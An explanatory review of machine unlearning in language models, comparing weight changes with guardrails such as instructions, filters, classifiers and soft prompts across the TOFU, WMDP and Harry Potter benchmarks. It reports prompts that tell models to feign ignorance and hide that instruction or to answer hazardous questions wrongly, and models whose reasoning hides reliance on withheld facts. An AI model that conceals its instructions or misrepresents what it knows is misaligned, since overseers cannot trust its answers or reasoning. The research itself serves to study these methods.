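# Refusing instead of forgetting: prompts and detectors as substitutes for unlearning in language models

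## Withholding knowledge and removing it

A large language model is a program that produces text one word fragment at a time. Training it on an enormous body of writing sets billions of numbers, called weights, which store whatever the model can later reproduce about chemistry, novels or private people. Machine unlearning is research into how to make a trained model lose a chosen part of that knowledge.

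People named in the training data may ask for deletion, for instance under the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation. Copyright holders object when a model reproduces their work. Developers may not want a chatbot to help someone build a biological weapon. In each case, developers can try to remove the information by changing the model's weights, or they can leave the weights alone and add guardrails, which are instructions, detectors and filters that keep the information from the user.

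### Why a fact has no address

Deleting a row from a database deletes the fact stored there, but a language model has no separate row for each fact. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment in a text with the real one, then shifts the model's weights very slightly to make the real one more probable. It adjusts the same set of numbers in this way an enormous number of times. A sentence about a novelist's birthplace therefore changes weights that the model also uses for other novelists, for towns and for English grammar, and nothing records which sentence caused which change.

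Researchers have some idea where language models tend to store facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method based on earlier evidence that facts are stored in the MLP layers, which repeat throughout the network. That narrows the search, but in a model of ordinary size these layers still contain billions of numbers.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes observed information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from that data. In the paper's example, the training data includes, in separate sentences, that Carlos will attend a party at Susan's home on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can produce the claim that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday even though no training sentence states it, so someone who wants that claim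 removed has no training example to identify.

### The retrained model as the standard

Removing the unwanted data from the training set and training a new model from scratch certainly works on observed information. The original definition of unlearning uses this retrained model as its standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state the definition formally in *Position*. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the retain set, which is the rest of D. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained on R alone. The definition compares distributions because training is random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions stay below some tolerance, and researchers may measure that distance on the weights or on the model's behaviour.

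Retraining a large model is expensive and discards the earlier training. To save most of that work, *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed splitting the data into shards, training a separate small model on each, and combining their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the data, starting from the last checkpoint before that data was used. But a developer has to build the model this way from the start, so the scheme doesn't help with a model already trained without it.

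As language models grew, some researchers adopted a much weaker goal. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) wanted the model's answers to unwanted prompts to differ as much as possible from the unwanted answers, while its behaviour elsewhere stayed close to the original. They explicitly distinguished this from matching a retrained model, and they counted a blank or nonsensical answer as a success. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate position in their survey, *SoK*. They still aim to match the retrained model, but only in its outputs, so a method can in principle qualify without changing the weights.

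These standards can rank the same two systems in opposite order. A retrained model may still get a question about a forgotten author partly right, because the name hints at a country or a book's title at its genre. A system that refuses every such question gives fewer correct answers, so it scores better on a test that counts only those, but it behaves less like the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues also give a reverse example, in which a developer trains a model on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems and must later remove their influence. If the model then declines those problems but solves harder ones using what it learned from the solutions, it passes an output test even though most of the influence remains.

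### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" now covers two aims: removal, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes some content less likely to appear in the output, whether or not the model still contains it. They list five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what the methods do.

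Suppressing information in a model's output does not replace removing it from the model. If a law requires that certain data play no part in a model, filtering the model's answers does not satisfy it. Removing data also does not guarantee that the model will never output it. A model retrained without a particular phone number can still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A good example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, but the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable mouse, which the model learned from people's holiday photographs.

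A model can reveal information it was never trained on. If a user supplies details about a person, a model trained only on similar people can combine those details with what it learned and correctly guess that person's health. People can also misuse harmless outputs, since an ordinary chemical fact may be the one missing piece for somebody with bad intentions. Both removal and suppression also tend to take out more than the developer intended.

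Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block images of him, so the system as a whole must keep information about what it withholds.

A guardrail can only suppress knowledge, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Changing the weights may remove the knowledge, or it may also just suppress it. Ren and colleagues class as suppression any training that teaches a model to reply "I don't know", and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that knowledge survives in the internal representations of models that had supposedly unlearned it.

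Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve the name "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model on a precisely defined forget set, and would describe guardrails as external filters. This naming rule seems sound, since it stops researchers from claiming one guarantee and testing another, but it does not settle whether a developer needs unlearning or guardrails. Bogen and colleagues, who are critical of loose claims about unlearning, think that in many cases the interested parties really care about suppression.

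### Where a guardrail can act

Suppose a model has learned from its training data that Tamsin Orrell, an invented novelist, was born in Whitby, and the developer wants to withhold this. When a user types "In which town was Tamsin Orrell born?", the developer can apply a guardrail at any of five points.

1. Before the question arrives, the developer has placed a hidden text in front of it, the system prompt, with an instruction not to reveal anything about Orrell. The model processes instruction and question together. Nothing enforces compliance, and Bogen and colleagues call such mechanisms generally imprecise.
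2. An input filter inspects the question. If it finds that the question concerns Orrell, it returns a refusal, and the model never receives the question at all.
3. Inside the model the question becomes lists of numbers, which each layer transforms and passes on. An added component can distort these numbers, so that the model in effect computes an answer to a garbled question. The original weights stay as they were.
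4. The model writes its answer piece by piece, giving every possible next fragment a score. Just before "Whitby" a guardrail can lower that fragment's score, either by subtracting the scores of a helper model or by blocking whatever matches a stored list of forgotten answers.
5. An output filter reads the finished sentence, "Tamsin Orrell was born in Whitby", and puts a refusal in its place. Since it has the answer in front of it, it can catch a question that never mentioned Orrell by name.

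Most of these arrangements depend on a detector, which is a rule or separate classifier that decides whether a text concerns the withheld topic. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes the common pattern: the weights stay fixed, the detector flags questions that belong to the forget set, and all others go straight to the model. If the detector misses a question about Orrell, the model answers in full. If it flags a question about the harbour at Whitby, the user gets a needless refusal, which researchers call over-refusal. A high refusal rate is therefore desirable only on the forget set.

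Prompts and filters appeal to developers mostly for practical reasons. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, requires a set of examples and many rounds of computation, and the developer has to repeat it for every model. A new line in a system prompt takes effect at once, and deleting the line undoes it. The developer can also lift a filter for some customers and keep it for others. A filter that does not fire leaves the answer unchanged, whereas early attempts to edit weights often damaged the model so badly that it produced gibberish on unrelated questions. Unlike filters, instructions accompany every question, and Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that an instruction could disturb answers unrelated to the forgotten topic.

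### TOFU and the Forget Quality score

Retraining a commercial model is too expensive to do just to have something to compare an unlearning method with. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using invented facts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all, and then fine-tuned two small models on them. Because the authors do not exist, the models could have learned about them only from this fine-tuning. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The stand-in for the retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the other authors, which takes little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

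Its main score, Forget Quality, takes three steps to compute. The first produces a Truth Ratio for each question in the forget set:

Truth Ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length, and the right answer is reworded because the model may have memorised the original phrasing. One question asks which genre the fictitious Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The reworded right answer names historical fiction, and a wrong one names romance. In a made-up example, a model that has learned about her assigns 0.5 to the right answer and an average of 0.1 to the wrong ones, for a ratio of 0.2. A model trained without any mention of her might assign 0.30 and 0.28, for a ratio of about 0.93.

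Next, one collects these ratios over the whole forget set for both the model under test and the retrained model, and draws each collection as a cumulative curve. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Forget Quality is the p-value of this test, roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same source. By the usual convention, a value below 0.05 distinguishes the two models, while a value near 1 gives no evidence of a difference. Maini and colleagues obtained about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% set for a model that had undergone no unlearning.

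The score has weaknesses that matter for everything built on it:

- A model that outputs gibberish gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities and can score well. Maini and colleagues point this out themselves, and pair the score with a second one, Model Utility, which measures what the model can still do on the retain set, on real authors and on general facts.
- A p-value depends on the amount of data. The 1% forget set has only 40 questions. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the gap between the curves must then exceed about 0.30 before it counts as significant, while with 400 questions 0.10 is enough. A high score on the smallest set is therefore the easiest to get.
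- The test looks at output probabilities and never at the weights. None of the four original baselines passed 0.05 on the 1% set, but within months *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 there with a method that works on the scores during generation.

Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters, which replace answers with refusals, would fail a test that compares them with a retrained model. They object that real users don't have a retrained model to compare against.

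### WMDP and dangerous knowledge

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 4,157 in the first release and 3,668 in the published conference version. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000. To avoid publishing hazardous information, they tested knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind.

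Random guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open model of the time, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before unlearning. The goal is to bring this score close to 25% without lowering scores on general tests. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to build a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help build one, since it may know the relevant facts without being able to combine them. To check the public questions as a proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that reviewers had judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

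WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, because knowledge of virology does not come from a list of documents that one could leave out. Experimenters use substitute data instead. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the relevant papers and documents supplied with the benchmark as its forget set and Wikipedia text as its retain set. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues hold that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability and cannot show unlearning in the strict sense. WMDP can test a filter or an instruction on equal terms with a change to the weights.

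### Who is asking

Whether suppression is enough depends largely on the user. Most people send ordinary questions through a website or programming interface and take the answer they get. Thaker and colleagues assume such a user, "honest but curious", who may well ask about the withheld topic but does not try to trick the system. As long as the guardrail detects the question, this user cannot tell a model that lacks the answer from one that withholds it.

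Other users with the same interface try to get round the guardrail to reach the knowledge still in the weights. They reword their questions based on earlier refusals or search systematically for an input that works. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, therefore claims only that suppression holds up against interface users under standard conditions. Li and colleagues consider this the main argument for removal, because a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even when its refusals fail. Thaker and colleagues reply that fine-tuning has also proved brittle, and that nobody had conclusively shown it to be harder to get round than a prompt or a filter.

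Some people hold the weights themselves, because the developer published them or because they leaked. The developer's filters do not come with the weights, and whoever runs the model decides whether to build new ones. Only removal would help here, and the same survey describes true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge. Thaker and colleagues use this case to argue for guardrails. If an earlier version of the weights is already public, unlearning in the next version does not change the old copies, so for privacy, unlearning makes sense only where the weights have stayed private, and there users see only outputs. The argument leaves out users who attack through the interface, whom their study sets aside. It also assumes that the law concerns only outputs, and they allow that future legal definitions may require a change to the weights.

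## A one-line instruction and a simple filter, tested on three benchmarks

In early 2024, most researchers who wanted a language model to forget something fine-tuned it, and they compared each new method with earlier ones. That March, Thaker and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared fine-tuning with two methods that need much less compute: putting an instruction before the question, and filtering the question or the answer. A version listed at the ICLR 2024 conference, *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter*, covers only the instructions. The longer study adds the filters and tests both methods on three benchmarks, with very uneven results.

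The study's models are now old, so its numbers are mostly of historical interest. But it gave later researchers simple methods to compare against. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) takes its prompting baseline from the study, and *ICCU* (2026) retests the study's filters on questions instead of answers.

### Telling a model to forget Harry Potter

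Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich created the first of the three benchmarks in 2023, when they tried to make Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. They listed words from the books with neutral substitutes, trained a second copy of the model to know the books even better, and used both to work out what a model that didn't know the books might write. They then fine-tuned the original model on the resulting text. To test the result, they gave the model 300 prompts about Harry Potter and had GPT-4 score each response from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books.

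Thaker and colleagues replaced the whole procedure with a two-sentence prompt. They asked the model to "provide answers without its knowledge as if you never knew about it" and not to tell anyone that it had unlearned anything. This halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, though 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same prompt, Llama-2-13B scored lower than Llama-2-7B did after those 20 steps of fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama model, including the fine-tuned ones.

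These results compare a large model given an instruction with a small model that was fine-tuned, so they can't show which method is better. Fine-tuning did better on the one model tested with both methods. They do suggest that the same instruction works better on more capable models, which tend to follow instructions more reliably.

Some answers revealed knowledge the models were supposed to withhold. When a prompt described a potion that lets the drinker take on another person's appearance, Llama-2-7B replied that it wasn't sure it had ever heard of such a thing, then named Polyjuice Potion and explained what it does. GPT-4 usually said only that it had no information. But when a prompt described a boy whose letter invites him to a certain kind of school, GPT-4 filled in "magic and wizardry" before declining to say more.

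The instruction also affected questions that had nothing to do with Harry Potter. Thaker and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on four standard multiple-choice tests and recorded the share of correct answers:

| Test | Original model | After 120 steps of fine-tuning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.639 |
| ARC-challenge (harder science) | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.455 |
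| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.336 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.189 |

In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings sensibly continues a short description of an everyday scene. Guessing gives 0.25, so with the instruction the model did worse than chance. Thaker and colleagues take this as a sign that such models are very sensitive to a question's wording. They ran these tests only on the 7B model, so it is unclear whether the instruction similarly lowered the scores of the larger models, which forgot better.

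### Filtering answers about invented authors

On TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors, a one-line instruction to forget certain authors did not change the model's answers at all. The model was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the benchmark's 4,000 questions. The study doesn't explain why the result differed from the one on Harry Potter. One likely reason is that the model had memorised the material. It generally reproduced the training answers word for word, and a general instruction may do little against such narrow training.

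Thaker and colleagues let the model answer and then filter its output. The simplest version gives a second model the finished answer and the names of the authors to forget, and asks whether the answer contains information about any of them. If the reply is yes, the user gets a fixed refusal. They tried GPT-4 as the second model, as well as a base Llama-2-7B that had never been trained on TOFU.

For a third detector, they added a classifier head to Llama-2-7B and trained only that head, a single layer that turns the model's internal numbers into a yes or a no. The fourth detector just searches for the authors' names, without using a model.

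The first figure in each table cell is the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system refused. The second is the share of questions about the other authors that it answered correctly.

| Detector | 2 authors forgotten | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 |
| Base Llama-2-7B | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 |
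| Trained classifier head | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Keyword matching | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 |

The refusal rate on the forget set means little on its own. With ten names on the list, base Llama has the best refusal rate in its column, 0.995, but only because it flagged almost everything, and users would have received about one in ten of the harmless answers. Thaker and colleagues don't know whether the length of the list or the particular names caused this. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the share of harmless answers that got through rose again when the list doubled to 20.

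GPT-4 did well throughout, but it had an unusual advantage because it had also written the invented authors' biographies. A hospital that wanted to withhold facts about its patients could hardly send every answer to another company's service for checking. The trained head avoids this problem because it runs on the developer's own machine, and training it takes only a single graphics card. But Thaker and colleagues trained a separate head for each forget set, and with 20 authors the head began to block harmless answers too.

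Keyword matching has nearly the best results in the table. It never blocked a harmless answer, and with two authors it made no mistakes. It works well on TOFU because nearly every question names exactly one author and concerns only that author, so finding the name solves the detection problem. Real users may ask about "the woman who wrote" some book, about two people at once, or about someone who shares a forgotten person's name. Thaker and colleagues don't expect keyword matching to work in general, and they recommend that benchmark builders make the facts depend on one another so that a name search is no longer enough.

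The keyword filter also made TOFU's Truth Ratio undefined. The ratio divides by the probability of the reworded right answer. Most of those answers contain the author's name, so the filter blocks them and their probability becomes zero. The Forget Quality score depends on the ratio, so it is undefined too. Researchers later disputed the use of Forget Quality on guardrails.

### Misses and false alarms

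The practical meaning of the trained head's near-perfect figures for two forgotten authors, 0.97 and 0.99, depends on how often people ask about those authors. The benchmark's authors are invented, so there is no real traffic to use as an example. Suppose instead that a service receives 100,000 questions, 100 of them about the forgotten authors.

- The filter catches 97 of the 100 questions about forgotten authors, and the model answers the other 3 in full.
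- Of the remaining 99,900 questions, the filter blocks 1%, so about 999 people with a harmless question get a refusal.

Users therefore see about 1,096 refusals, and only 97 of them, or 9%, are warranted. In general, if p is the share of questions about the withheld topic, F the refusal rate on those questions and R the share of harmless questions that get an answer, then

warranted share of refusals = pF ÷ (pF + (1 − p)(1 − R))

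The same filter looks much better on TOFU because 40 of the benchmark's 4,000 questions concern the two authors to be forgotten. It makes about 39 warranted refusals and 40 needless ones. Warranted refusals outnumber needless ones only if at least one question in 98 concerns the forgotten authors, and few people who request deletion come up that often.

The other detectors make different errors on the same traffic. GPT-4's figures for two authors imply 5 full answers and about 200 needless refusals. The trained head with 20 authors still lets only 3 questions through but needlessly refuses nearly 7,000, because its second figure fell from 0.99 to 0.93. Keyword matching with 20 authors lets 8 through and needlessly refuses almost none. Which detector is best depends on how much harm each error does. A full answer may breach a promise to a person who asked for deletion, while a needless refusal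 mostly annoys someone.

The figure of 3 full answers is also much less certain than it looks. Two authors account for only 40 questions, so 0.97 most likely means that the head missed one. By the usual 95% interval, one miss in 40 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 13%. The study also mentions no separate test questions for this head, so the head may have been trained on the same questions that produced the 0.97 score. The calculation also assumes that the model refused every harmless question it didn't answer correctly, but it may have answered a few of them wrong.

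### Weapons questions with one-letter answers

An output filter doesn't work on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because the model answers only with a letter such as "C". That answer looks the same whether the question was about making a pathogen more infectious or about photosynthesis, so a filter needs the question as input to tell the two apart.

Thaker and colleagues first tried an instruction alone: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." They then built an input filter from Llama-2-7B, with no special training on the benchmark's material. The filter checks whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, the main model gets the question with an instruction to give a random incorrect answer. An earlier step lets through questions on other subjects, such as history, because the filter would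 otherwise reject them as unsuitable for these exams.

They compared the results with published figures for RMU, the method that came with the benchmark. RMU trains the model's weights so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing while ordinary text does not. The last column of the table shows results for a classifier head like the one used on TOFU. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the bottom row, which gives MT-Bench conversation scores out of 10.

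| Subject | Original | RMU | Instruction | Filter | Trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hazardous (lower is better)* | | | | | |
| Biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 31.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 | 37.4 | 39.8 |
| Chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| *Harmless (higher is better)* | | | | | |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 54.9 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 41.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
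| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| All general subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 46.1 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 6.81 | 6.48 | 6.45 |

RMU clearly beat the filter on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where its scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The filter did better on chemistry, but that shows little about how filters compare with unlearning. RMU's chemistry score is identical to the original model's, which suggests that its training didn't cover chemistry.

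RMU did most of its damage to harmless subjects close to the hazardous ones. It lowered the virology score to roughly chance and the computer security score by 20 points, while the filter lowered them by about 4 points and 1 point. Across all general subjects, the two methods score within a point of each other. Someone worried mainly about weapons would prefer RMU, but the filter would be better for keeping a useful virology tutor.

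The filter's 47.5% on hazardous biology is a poor result, since the score would have been zero if the filter had caught every hazardous question and the model had always answered wrongly as told. Either the filter passed many questions as suitable for a college exam, or the model gave correct answers despite the instruction. The study doesn't show which. Even a perfect filter of this kind would reveal the model's knowledge through a score far below the 25% expected from guessing, because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it every time.

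As on TOFU, the filter benefited from how the benchmark was built. The hazardous questions are expert-level, while the harmless ones in neighbouring subjects come largely from college material, so a test for "college exam" separates them fairly well. Outside the benchmark, the same rule would probably flag a researcher's advanced but harmless question about vaccines.

The trained head did better, but only after a change in training data. Thaker and colleagues first trained it on the scientific documents supplied with the benchmark, and it did no better than chance on the actual questions, perhaps because articles look so unlike exam questions. They then trained it on half of the exam questions and tested it on the other half. It matched RMU on hazardous biology and kept virology at 49.4, the best combination in the table. Thaker and colleagues are cautious about this result because RMU was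 not trained on the benchmark's questions. They argue, however, that a deployed service could similarly train its filter on its users' questions.

### Curious users and what the benchmarks measured

All these results assume Thaker and colleagues' "honest but curious" user. This user has to mean well and also phrase questions much as the benchmark does, because the study's own failures came from ordinary questions. The prompts about the potion and the school never mention Harry Potter, but the model still gave the answer away. On WMDP, switching from free answers to multiple choice made an output filter useless.

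Thaker and colleagues concede that instructions may be especially easy for attackers to bypass, but they add that other researchers had already extracted Harry Potter material from Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuned model. They also mention that a user with only ordinary access might learn something about deleted data by comparing a model's answers before and after the deletion.

All three benchmarks test only outputs. Thaker and colleagues' main conclusion is that researchers need measures that can distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning. They think researchers who value a change to the weights for its own sake should measure the weights directly.

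The evidence for this is more mixed than the study's summary, "comparable to finetuning", suggests. On Harry Potter, fine-tuning beat the instruction on the same model. On WMDP, RMU beat the simple filter in biology and cybersecurity. Thaker and colleagues concede that these filters would fail TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, and that their accuracy figures on TOFU aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's own scores for fine-tuned models. The results do support a narrower claim, that a good score on any of these benchmarks is no evidence that the knowledge has gone, because systems that plainly still contain it can score well.

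The study also found that fine-tuned models tended to make up an answer about the forgotten topic, while models with an instruction more often said they couldn't help, which is safer when people rely on the answers. Thaker and colleagues suggest using an instruction to hide revoked data until the developer can fine-tune the model, and using the model's replies under that instruction as examples for the fine-tuning. They think fine-tuning may be better when there are many deletion requests, because a guardrail becomes slower and less accurate as the list of what it must block grows.

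### Instructions to newer models

More recent models follow an instruction to forget far more closely. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), published in October by researchers at ByteDance and Zhejiang University, studies how to train the effect of an instruction into a model's weights. For comparison, the researchers first measured the effect of the instruction on its own. They chose ten famous people the models knew well, including Stephen King, Confucius and Warren Buffett.

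Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers, is instructed to feign complete ignorance of the ten people and to conceal that it has been told to. It should also leave them out of answers to broader questions where they would naturally come up. The score, which is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in order in the model's reply, fell from 50.0 to 1.5.

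The instruction did some damage to related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, with scores on two sets of questions falling from 42.3 to 36.3 and from 29.7 to 24.9. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 90.6 without the instruction and 90.9 with it, so its performance did not collapse as Llama-2's did on HellaSwag.

Two other models gave similar results on the ten people. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 69.1 to 2.9, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 48.7 to 0.5. On the first set of related facts, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 76.8 to 59.4 and GPT-OSS-20B only from 50.0 to 47.3. We can't tell from these figures which model follows instructions best, because Zhang and colleagues adapted a separate instruction for each model until it had a large effect. The one for GPT-OSS-20B tells the model to work out the true answer and compare it with a list of names and aliases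 before deciding whether to withhold it.

Standard fine-tuning methods for forgetting barely changed the score in the same experiment. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scores ranged from 48.9 to 51.0 with these methods, compared with 50.0 for the untouched model. Zhang and colleagues warn that even a very low score on these questions does not show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

A model can also leave a fact out of its answers while still relying on it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this by telling models that their knowledge ended at an earlier date. On direct questions, such as who is president of the United States, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. The success rate dropped to about 19.2% when the question depended on a later event without mentioning it. In one example, a model given a 2018 cutoff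 has to predict the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The correct answer is 2020, the planned year, because the pandemic that moved the games to 2021 came after the cutoff.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same leak in forecasts. Nine models, including GPT-5.1, were given 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Every model's training data extended past the outcomes of 201 questions, while the other 276 had outcomes too recent for any model to know. The instruction should have made the models forecast both groups equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, where outcomes are much more widely reported.

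The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li, Wang and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 forecast slightly better on questions that were new to both.

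Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the leak. About 98% of it didn't mention anything after the cutoff, and the models trained to reason had both the cleanest reasoning and the larger gaps. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* seems to point the other way, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded on about 70% of the indirect questions, far more than the ordinary models. But on that test, a model can work out that the Olympics come every four years and pick 2020 from two options. It has no such rule for working out what a model ignorant of the outcome would forecast, and the supposedly forgotten fact can raise its probability from 60% to 80% without appearing in the reasoning.

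## Wrong answers and trained prompts placed before the question

A plain instruction to withhold information works only if the model complies. Two other methods also leave the weights unchanged but put something other than an instruction before the question. In-context unlearning adds a wrong answer about the item to be forgotten, and soft prompting adds a short string of trained numbers.

### Showing the model a wrong answer

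Language models pick up patterns from examples in their prompt. If a prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label the next review in the same way without further training. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, used this ability to make a model forget. In their example, a model has learned from a table of personal records that Alice's score is "positive", and her record has to go. Every later prompt then has three parts:

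1. Alice's record, with its label changed at random, say to "neutral".
2. A few other training records with their correct labels, which keep the model from overcorrecting.
3. The new query.

The aim is to match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. A model can usually label a film review it has never seen, because the text shows whether the critic liked the film. Training on that review mostly adds confidence, and the wrong label is meant to remove only that extra confidence.

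To check this, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on different samples of the data, so that about half of them had been trained on any given item. They then tried to tell from a model's confidence whether it had unlearned an item or had never been trained on it. They set the test to raise a false alarm 1% of the time, so guessing would also catch 1% of the unlearned items. On a question-answering dataset, with ten items to unlearn, the test caught about 2.5% of items before unlearning and 1.4% afterwards. The test was only slightly better than guessing to begin with, and unlearning removed most of that advantage but lowered the model's accuracy on other questions from 72.2% to 60.3%. With five items, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.7%, but the test still caught 1.8%.

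The method works only if the prompt contains the forgotten item. When Pawelczyk and colleagues put a wrong label on a different training item, the test detected clearly more of the forgotten items. The prompt therefore grows with every deletion. On Llama-2-7B, one answer took 0.42 seconds with one deleted item in the prompt and 1.64 seconds with 20, the most they tried. They call larger requests infeasible with the current design. A developer could insert only the items relevant to each question, but would then need a detector to match questions to items.

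The developer also has to keep the data it promised to delete and attach it to users' queries. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct such prompts. Maini and colleagues dismiss the method as prompt engineering that gives no "real privacy" under the right to be forgotten. Their criticism seems fair if the law requires removal, though Pawelczyk and colleagues also offer the method as a patch until the developer can deploy a retrained model.

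*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the experiments mainly test classification rather than knowledge, and that producing wrong outputs isn't true forgetting. This objection is stronger for facts than for film reviews. Nobody can work out from the question alone where the invented novelist Tamsin Orrell was born. If the prompt gives her birthplace as Penzance, the model will probably answer "Penzance", whereas a retrained model would guess or answer that it doesn't know.

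### Training a prompt that contains no words

Before a language model processes a text, it turns each word fragment into a list of numbers called a vector. A developer can also train extra vectors that correspond to no real word and put them in front of the user's text. Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained between 10 and 50 such vectors to make a model forget. Training minimises a total loss made of three parts:

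L = L_forget + α · L_retain + β · L_KL

- L_forget is low when the model gives a generic answer, such as "unknown" or "neutral", to items in the forget set.
- L_retain is low when the model still gives the right answer to items in the retain set.
- L_KL measures how far the vectors shift the model's probabilities on the retain set from their original values.

The constants α and β set how much the second and third parts count. Training adjusts the vectors according to how each one affects the loss, while the weights stay frozen.

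Bhaila and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B until it had nearly memorised three datasets, then trained vectors for each dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after adding the vectors. The middle column covers items that resemble the forget set but were not used in training.

| Forget set | Forget set | Similar unseen items | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews that mention certain people | 99.7 → 13.0 | 96.1 → 16.1 | 99.9 → 99.2 |
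| Groups of similar Yelp reviews | 99.5 → 55.0 | 98.8 → 60.2 | 99.3 → 89.7 |
| Hazardous biology questions from WMDP | 98.1 → 5.4 | 62.7 → 3.2 | 99.7 → 99.4 |

The same vectors precede every question, so the developer doesn't need a separate detector, but the vectors must make the model respond differently to the two sets. The vectors worked well when the forget set had an obvious marker, such as a person's name, and much less well on the long Yelp reviews. The middle column shows that they respond to the topic and not to individual training items. That suits a developer who wants to withhold a topic, but not one who must delete a single customer's review and keep similar reviews by others.

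Soft prompts need a fairly large forget set, unlike in-context unlearning, which has trouble with large ones. When Bhaila and colleagues trained on only a quarter of the film reviews, accuracy on similar unseen reviews fell only to 39.8%, compared with 17.4% when they used all the reviews with the same settings. Training also requires access to the model's weights, so a customer who only rents the model through an interface can't do it. Bhaila and colleagues did not test the method against attackers.

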